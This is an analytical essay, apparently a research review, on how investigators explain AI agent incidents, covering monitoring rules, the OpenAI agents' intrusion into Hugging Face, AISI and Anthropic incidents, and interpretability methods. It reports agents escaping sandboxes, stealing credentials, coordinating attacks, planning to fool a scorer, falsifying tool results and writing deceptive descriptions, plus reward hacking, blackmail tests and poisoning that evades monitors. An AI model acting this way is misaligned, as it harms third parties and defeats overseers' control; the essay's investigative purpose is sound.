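False alarms could quickly outnumber attacks. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 tickets a day and one in 500 leads it to a new address for an innocent reason. The rule would produce ten false alarms a day. If a real attack came every three months, there would be about 900 false alarms for each one. Analysts tired of these may raise the threshold. According to tianpan.co, a rule loosened to accommodate an agent's normal traffic can stay on long after it has stopped catching attacks.

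*New Mandiant special report* (Tanya, 2026), a post by a Google employee, narrows the rule to a "sensitive" database and an "unauthorized" external call. That would remove many of the false alarms, but somebody has to label the databases and keep a list of authorised addresses. An organisation with such a list could block every other address, which would be better than receiving an alert after the data had gone.

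Published rules have similar limits. *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*, a rule from the security software company Elastic, applies to AI tools running on employees' computers. It raises an alert when such a tool starts a program that encodes or compresses data and that program contacts an outside address within 30 seconds. Elastic considers this sequence highly suspicious but warns that developers uploading training data may trigger the alert. The rule also requires one program to do both, so an agent that compressed files with one program and sent them with another would not trigger it.

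Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* flags AI tools on Apple computers that contact unfamiliar domains. To limit false alarms, Elastic exempts more than 100 domains and patterns, including Amazon's cloud and the code-sharing site GitHub. It still labels the rule's noise as medium, because new plug-ins and changes to a vendor's servers can cause alerts. The exemptions are reasonable because programmers use these services all day, but attackers can also open accounts on them.

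The shop could catch the refund with a much simpler rule, which would flag any refund that no member of staff approved on an order the courier marked as delivered. It would work for every cause on the list and for a dishonest employee. The rule needs the courier's records and the shop's approval records, which the SOC may not have, but the accounts department could run it every evening. Better still, the refund tool could make the same check before paying.

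### What the surveys measured

Nobody seems to have published a direct count of how many SOCs monitor their organisations' AI applications. The closest-sounding figure is in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), where 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools in their own work, for example to investigate alerts. An analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a suspicious file may never have seen a log from the company's support agent, and Crowley reports no question about monitoring such systems.

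The other figures come from Bromiley and from a poll by ISACA, an association for IT audit, security and governance professionals. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) gives the wording closest to the original questions.

| Survey and sample | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Crowley, 444 people in monitoring or security operations | Whether AI is a defined part of SOC operations | 36% yes; another 43% use it outside the defined workflow |
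| Bromiley, 536 IT and security professionals | The organisation's approach to AI risk | 36% have a formal programme |
| Bromiley, same sample | The team's governance work on AI | 16% monitor for breaches |
| ISACA, more than 3,400 professionals | Ability to investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators | 43% completely or fairly confident |
| ISACA, same sample | How quickly the organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident | 56% do not know |

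Bromiley's 16% is not a reliable measure of SOC coverage. The shares for the four governance activities he lists add up to 91%, which suggests that respondents could choose only one. If so, a team that both tests and monitors its AI systems might appear only under testing. All 536 respondents also worked for organisations that were using AI or planning to, so the results do not represent companies in general. Security leaders gave a more favourable picture, with 50% of a separate group of 57 reporting a formal AI risk programme.

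In the European part of ISACA's poll, which had 681 respondents in February 2026, 42% were confident in their organisation's ability to investigate and explain an incident, but only 11% were completely confident. In the full results, 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. The poll measured confidence, and many respondents work in audit or privacy, so someone who does not know how to stop an AI system may have a colleague who does.

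Factories and office buildings have had networked control systems for many years, yet only 16% of respondents to Crowley's survey said their SOC covered all the at-risk systems of this kind, and another 29% said it covered some. SOCs have been slow to take on unfamiliar equipment before, so it would be surprising if they had already caught up with AI agents, though this is an analogy and not a measurement.

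### Containment without a cause

The obvious objection is that monitoring records what an agent did but not why. Defenders of ordinary monitoring can reply that stopping an incident seldom requires knowing the cause. The shop could disable the refund tool or revoke its credential within minutes, and the refunds would stop whether they came from an injection, a bad update or chance.

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a test in which agents had open internet access and the task of solving a security challenge. On 28 July 2026, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff started to review the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project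 on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They did not need to know why the agent had acted to do this, and when AISI published the report, it still could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

Such an alert can come late. In the same incident, the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. Before the alert, one agent had invented people to press a maintainer to accept its code, and others had found and used accounts it left behind. The agent's use of Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub triggered the alert. If it had stayed with GitHub's ordinary service, a rule with Elastic's exemptions would not have flagged the traffic. AISI accepts that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

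*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June while researching spending on medicines. Services Australia, the agency responsible, did not hear about it until 10 September, 12 weeks later. Goli, an engineer at Capital One, points out that several permitted steps can add up to an outcome nobody intended, which is hard to catch with a rule that examines one step at a time. Infrastructure alerts also featured in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

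The cause matters more when somebody has to decide whether to switch the agent back on. AISI found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. Correcting the prompt would not have been enough, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs with the right instructions. AISI therefore decided to restrict internet access further, monitor tests as they run, and check that tasks are solvable. The first two would help whatever the cause, which supports the case for ordinary security.

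The shop could do the same by putting an approval check in its refund tool, which would be sensible even if the investigation went no further. But if an altered policy page caused the refund, the agent might still promise money to other customers in its replies, which the check doesn't cover. To rule that out, the shop needs the text that the model received during the run.

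## The view that an agent's transcript can explain what it did

An agent's transcript is the ordered record of one run. It contains everything the model received, the tool calls it made, their results, and its written reasoning if somebody kept it. A faulty payment program doesn't write a paragraph about why a refund seems justified before it pays, but a language model often does. People who think the transcript can explain what the agent did would read that paragraph much as they would read the emails of an employee who had made the same payment.

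In the refund case, the model might have written that, according to the ticket, a manager had already approved the payment. If the investigator found that claim in the ticket, it would be good evidence of an injection. If the model's reasoning relied on the page about lost parcels instead, that would point to the document store. But the model might have written only that the customer sounded upset and the rule probably didn't matter. The investigator would then know how the model justified the refund, but not whether a model update, a flaw from training or chance had led it to write that.

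The most complete test of this view is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. Three investigations followed, each with different evidence.

### The break-in

To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI turned off the usual cyber safeguards and tested the models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to exploit that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Most of the agents later involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

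Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On 8 July, agents began leaving notes for each other on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. Agents also found a way to reach the internet through the server. On 10 July, one of them found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and by the following afternoon agents were running commands on its production servers. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

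### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort through its security records. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an attacker from an investigator submitting attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. The company correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it could not identify the model.

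Hugging Face later produced a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated timeline of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agents had taken over someone else's server and used it as a base. To reconstruct the actions, Hugging Face matched its own records with some of the agents' logs, which it retrieved from that server while stopping the attack. Investigators can't count on an attacker leaving logs on a machine they can reach.

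This evidence was very good for working out what had happened. Hugging Face could list the commands, trace the stolen credentials and establish that five datasets were the only customer content the agents had accessed. The names and contents of those datasets suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, so Hugging Face reasonably guessed from the commands that the whole intrusion was meant to steal the test's solutions. The summary of its timeline refers to "the agent", in the singular, but OpenAI's records later showed that about 700 agents had taken part.

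### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI had much better evidence, including the agents' written reasoning, but took a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An earlier warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents probing machines on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and noticed that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable, and the next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents' messages mattered.

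On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights. The investigation led to an outside storage account where agents had been keeping files, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

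OpenAI identified its agents by matching credentials and account names, as it might have done with any human intruder, without needing to understand the agents' reasoning. But that reasoning could have identified them ten days earlier. On 10 July, the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials wrote "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" and noted that they were valid for several accounts.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This seems likely, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But the monitor would have had to distinguish the attack from a lot of ordinary cheating, and OpenAI built the current system already knowing what it had missed.

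### How outsiders read 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI also invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, under an agreement that let OpenAI redact their report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning, which Anthropic, for example, withholds from its customers. They also had a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files. The investigators pieced the entries together into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

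Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them in six days, or even six months. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. For each behaviour of interest, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human, the model went through every transcript, picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then wrote up the results, and the investigators checked what they could.

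The messages on the board were hard to understand alone, because agents wrote them in a compressed jargon and signed them with names they had made up. The investigators therefore traced messages back to runs:

1. They took a message from the board.
2. They searched the transcripts for the tool call that had written it, which identified the run and the reasoning that came just before.
3. They looked for other runs that had read the message and checked what those agents did next.

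This let them follow an instruction from the agent that gave it to the agents that carried it out. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The method worked well only after they had most of the transcripts. At first they thought the word "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of some project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

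#### Checking for missing transcripts

Tracing also showed them that most of the activity they were investigating was missing from their data. By their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and could locate the author of only three. OpenAI did the same with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace only a quarter.

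OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for runs that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues already had some of them. This time, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and a probable author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it, because some broke off early and others had lost material when an agent's environment reset.

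Those percentages are rough. One miss in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true share as low as about 95%, and 93 successes are consistent with anything from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity fits the second figure fairly well. The check also starts from messages on the main board, so it cannot reveal an agent that never used the board. The investigators know that agents also exchanged some files and messages elsewhere.

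#### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts came with approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. To estimate these, the investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They spaced the other steps evenly between those moments. If an agent checked the clock at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with 20 steps in between, they would place the tenth step at about 14:05.

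The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. These tests were easier than the real task because known times tend to come in clusters. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates for those were all within a few minutes.

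This is accurate enough to establish that hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, but not to show which of two agents had an idea first if they wrote it down a minute apart. That order could matter to an investigator who wanted to know whether one agent influenced the other.

### The agents' reasons

The transcripts changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted the test's solutions, and OpenAI likewise describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, which was more useful than the solutions.

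The agents held back from using it because they thought they would be caught. Their instructions said they would fail if they used any method other than the specified flaw. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. They searched Hugging Face mainly for information about how the scorer worked, so they could fool it.

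OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without accessing Hugging Face. I know of no way to infer a mistaken belief like this from a list of commands, and an investigator with only Hugging Face's evidence would have had no reason to suspect it.

An AI analyst labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or the records of other agents' attempts, 66 in shared credentials or infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. It also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels closely and consider those two motives hard to separate. The range of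 motives suggests that Hugging Face's guess was more incomplete than wrong. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were looking for anything useful.

The agents' written reasoning is also evidence against the innocent explanation that they took Hugging Face to be part of the test. In the small sample of transcripts that investigators searched, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. An agent working from a hacked server asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

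### What the transcripts could not settle

Most of these findings relied on AI analysts that made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved it.

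GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out. They also say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute. A sensible precaution next time would be to have a model from another developer repeat the most important searches.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results, apparently as small tests. An early search for deception missed this.

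The investigators also could not question the research model that had driven the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators therefore could not rerun any part of the incident, or give the model a solvable task to see whether it would leave Hugging Face alone. They had only what the agents had written at the time, and it is hard to tell whether a model's written reasoning is truthful.

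The three investigations ended up answering different questions:

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Commands, credentials and data on its own systems | The route from the test environment to Hugging Face | How the agents shared out the work |
| Whose agents were they? | Unknown when it announced the break-in | Its own, from matching credentials and accounts | About 95% ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
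| Why did they break in? | Probably to steal solutions | To find solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Why was the model inclined to do this? | No evidence | Habits that training had rewarded | Outside the agreed scope |

### OpenAI's account of the training

The last row needs evidence from before the incident. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took orders from strangers on a message board. The investigators could not pursue this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

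OpenAI's own explanation is based on how it trains its models. It partly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including cheating. OpenAI found that training runs that contributed to the research model had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. In the runs that OpenAI reviewed, agents increasingly cheated as the first agent did and probed their surroundings for ways round obstacles as the second did.

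The message board developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to situations where the tool was unavailable. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. In one training run OpenAI studied, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

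The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to end up on the board. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

OpenAI produced this account by using AI to search the reasoning from millions of training and evaluation runs. In a sense this supports the case for transcripts, since even the explanation from training depended on them. The account is plausible, and nobody outside the company had the records to produce it. But it mostly shows that certain habits grew while training rewarded them. To establish that the rewards caused the break-in, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it behaved differently.

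The research model's training can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack too. On 19 July, a third model, with different final training, found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of Artifactory. The setting also mattered. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

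OpenAI calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is a little generous, because more than a fifth of the benchmark had never been solved by any model, and agents had been leaving each other notes for two months.

### Anthropic's second look at its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The saved transcripts both revealed the break-ins and helped to explain them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents went through 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

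In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines why the models acted as they did. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the real internet. An easy explanation is that the models made an honest mistake and whoever set up the tests was at fault.

According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the assessment contradicts Anthropic's July explanation and establishes that the model's reasoning was biased. If so, an honest mistake does not fully explain the incidents, and the company drew two different conclusions about the same three incidents within six weeks, although no one disputed what the models had done. The later judgement is somewhat easier to believe because it is less flattering to Anthropic's models.

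OpenAI's agents often wrote plainly that they were exceeding their task, so an investigator could believe what they wrote. Claude's biased reasoning was harder to use, and noze mentions a monitor that accepted the model's own argument. An investigator who didn't check the argument against the rest of the transcript could easily accept it too.

Misconfiguration cannot explain every such case, because the testers in the AISI incident had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies that model as Claude Mythos 5. The September assessment does not cover the incident, but Anthropic plans to examine those transcripts as well.

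The shop could face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the support agent had written that the courier's delivery record was probably a mistake. The investigator could check the context window for evidence of this. If there was none, the transcript would show the excuse the model gave for the refund, but not why it accepted such a weak one.

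## The view that the cause must be sought inside the model

Another model might have passed the order to staff if given the same ticket and flimsy excuse. People who want to look inside the model think this difference between models is the cause that matters. They would look for it in the weights and the training that set them, because a transcript contains only what the model wrote before issuing the refund.

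This view has gained support because some newer models write down less of their work. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, an investigator could have a complete transcript of a bad refund and find no reasons in it.

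### No line of code to point to

If the shop's ordinary code had approved the refund, a programmer could find the faulty line. A language model also runs on code, but that code only specifies how to multiply and add numbers, and it is the same whether the model approves or refuses the refund.

Llama 3.3 70B, for example, is a downloadable model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. It splits a text into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of 8,192 numbers. The vectors pass through 80 layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, multiplies the numbers by its weights and adds the result to the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. That token joins the text, and the process repeats. These intermediate vectors are part of the model's activations.

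The model called the refund tool because the tokens of that call were probable enough. Those probabilities depended on a vast number of weights, which the model also uses to translate letters and write recipes. Training set the weights through a huge number of small adjustments, so nobody chose any one of them and no document explains what each is for. No line of code explains the call either, so an investigator has to measure what made the refund more probable.

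### What it would take to log the internals

The shop might wish that someone had recorded the activations during the run. Storing one vector of 8,192 numbers for each of the 80 layers, at two bytes per number, takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. A run of 100,000 tokens would take about 131 gigabytes. The text would take about 0.4 megabytes, so the activations are more than 300,000 times larger.

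The refund was a short run. Its last model call, which repeated all the earlier text, came to 4,260 tokens including the reply, so one set of vectors would take about 5.6 gigabytes. If the agent handled 5,000 tickets of that length a day, the daily total would be about 28 terabytes, excluding most of the numbers computed within each layer. The provider would have to do the recording, because the model runs on its servers.

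There is little need to record all this, because anyone who has the weights and the text can recompute the activations. Random sampling doesn't affect the result, since the investigator feeds in the words the model actually produced and does not let it choose new ones. The recomputed values are only approximate, because different chips and ways of grouping requests round numbers slightly differently. Recomputing the activations also avoids having to recover them from chip memory, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call "largely aspirational".

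Looking for the cause inside the model requires the exact weights and the exact text, including any raw reasoning. The shop doesn't have the weights and often doesn't have the reasoning. The provider has the weights but may have deleted the text. As a cheap precaution, the shop could save the full context window and the provider could keep every model version it has sold.

### Tracing the refund to training examples

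Suppose the provider suspects that certain training examples taught the model to give in to upset customers. The most direct test would be to train the model again without them, which is usually far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, offer an estimate. They measure how much some output would have changed if one training example had counted slightly more:

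```
influence of z  =  − ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)
```

Here θ is the list of weights, z is a training example, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that example. The investigator chooses f, the output to explain. For the refund, f could be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the refund call after the recorded text. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find how f would change if each weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is ∇f.
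2. Find how the loss on example z would change in the same way. This is ∇L.
3. Estimate how the trained weights would have shifted if z had counted slightly more. This step uses H, the Hessian, a table of how the slopes of the average loss change as the weights change.
4. Multiply that shift by the slopes of f. A positive result means that the example made the refund more probable.

Removing one example from a set of n lowers f by about its influence divided by n. In a set of a million, removing an example with an influence of 200,000 would lower f by 0.2. That would reduce the probability of a refund from 10% to about 8%, a very large effect for a single example.

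For 70 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also treats examples one at a time. If a thousand similar examples taught the habit together, removing any one of them would make little difference, and each might get a low score. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces new attempts as training goes on, so there is no fixed set of examples to rank. OpenAI blamed that kind of training for the habits behind the Hugging Face break-in.

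Even with a good ranking, an investigator has to read the top examples and recognise what is wrong with them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude was asked for training examples that would make a small research model misaligned without being flagged by a monitor like those that screen Anthropic's training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by disguising the behaviour as fiction or role-play. The setup was deliberately one-sided, and Anthropic has other defences. Still, an investigator who found a short story at the top of the ranking could easily dismiss it as an error of the method.

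The harm may depend on how training examples are mixed rather than on any single example. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about as often as before the training. When they mixed the same kind of examples with clean ones, so that only 20% were poisoned, the rate rose to 16% when the prompt included that instruction but did not change under an ordinary prompt.

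Their explanation is that the clean examples supplied a contrast. In the poisoned set, the task and the instruction always appeared together, so training linked the cheating to the task in general. Once the model had also seen the task without the instruction or the cheating, training linked the cheating to the instruction. The experiments used small models and specially built data, but an auditor who tested only the poisoned file would have passed it, and part of the explanation lies in the clean examples, which had nothing wrong with them.

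Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, describe a similar puzzle in Google DeepMind's own models. They studied three traits of a Gemini model trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, often written by another model called the teacher. The traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering out examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove it. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the replies removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts did not. Engels and Nanda concluded that both traits came largely from the teacher, but they still did not know which examples passed them on.

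Given these results, the provider in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case would need to retrain the model without the poisoned examples to justify its high confidence.

### Comparing the model before and after an update

If the bad refunds began the day after a model update, the investigator can focus on the update. Running both versions on the saved ticket should show whether the update mattered, and comparing their weights may then show what it changed.

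Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a table of differences for each part of the model, which is no easier to read than the weights themselves. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* simplifies each table with singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra. It splits the difference ΔW into a sum of simple pieces:

```
ΔW  =  σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + ...
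```

Each piece responds to one pattern in its input (v) by pushing the output in one direction (u) with strength σ. The method keeps only the strongest piece. The paper reports that this isolates the planted behaviour, meaning that much of fine-tuning's effect on the model's behaviour was concentrated in one direction per table.

That result comes from AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each behaviour with a technique that limits the change in a table to 64 such pieces, out of the thousands possible. The changes were therefore fairly concentrated from the start, which may not be true of an ordinary update.

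Researchers can compare activations in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than methods that relied on prompting alone. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, and that behaviours with more diffuse origins may be harder to find. The flattery that followed the GPT-4o update may have had such origins.

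### Reading and changing activations

The investigator may also want to know what information the model was using when it called the refund tool. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build one, the provider could collect several hundred tickets, half with staff approval and half without, run them through the model, and save one activation vector per ticket, always from the same layer. It would then fit a list of numbers w and a constant b so that the score w·a + b is positive when the vector a comes from an approved ticket and negative otherwise. A positive score just before the refund call would suggest that the model had represented this order as approved.

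A yes-or-no probe tests only for what the provider thought to look for. It can also sometimes detect information in the activations that made no difference to the output. Changing the activations and checking whether the output changes therefore gives stronger evidence of what caused the behaviour.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this using a technique that picks out concepts a model is ready to put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the technique finds a direction in the activations that tends to make the model write that word later. In one example, described in the research review *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed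 from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps redirected between 54% and 70% of the answers.

In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, "leverage" and "fake" appeared in the readings before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed 28 directions linked to recognising a test. After that, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and committed blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This is much better evidence of cause than a written remark about being tested, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too.

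The provider could try the same with the refund. If "approved" appeared in the readings just before the tool call, the provider could remove the corresponding direction and see whether the call became less likely. But Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misbehaviour may bypass these representations. If training had made such refunds routine, the provider might find no such direction to remove.

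### Translating activations into text

A list of single words is hard to interpret, so researchers have trained models to describe activations in sentences. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, such as what the model that produced them was about to do. This training requires many activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody can be sure what an activation represents.

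Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, a description is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, and training improves both copies by this measure.

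The score does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions still became more informative during training. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the model sometimes replied in Russian for no obvious reason, and auditors used the descriptions to trace this to malformed training data. Outside experiments with planted faults, there are few published cases in which investigators traced a behaviour to the data responsible by reading activations.

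The same audit used the descriptions to look for signs that the model believed it was being tested. These signs appeared at a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote anything to suggest that belief. The rate was 4% in ordinary conversations, which served as a control. Such rates can be informative over many runs, but one suspicious description from one refund is very weak evidence, because a run in which nothing was wrong might well produce the same description.

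The descriptions also contain invented details. Recurring themes are more reliable than specifics, so "approval" appearing in the descriptions of a dozen neighbouring tokens would deserve more attention than a manager's name that appeared once. The amount of output required also limits how much anyone can check. At 300 tokens per description, describing every token of the refund run at a single layer would take almost 1.3 million tokens. A sensible investigator would start with the few tokens before the tool call and compare any finding with the saved text.

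### Searching for a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. If the customer's ticket contained a trigger, the model might approve this refund and still pass every ordinary test afterwards.

Investigators cannot try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. If they have the weights, they can use gradients, as influence functions do, to search for text that makes the refund call much more probable. They can also look for inputs that produce unusual activations. Finding a phrase from the ticket would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but finding nothing would not rule one out, because the backdoor may have a different kind of trigger.

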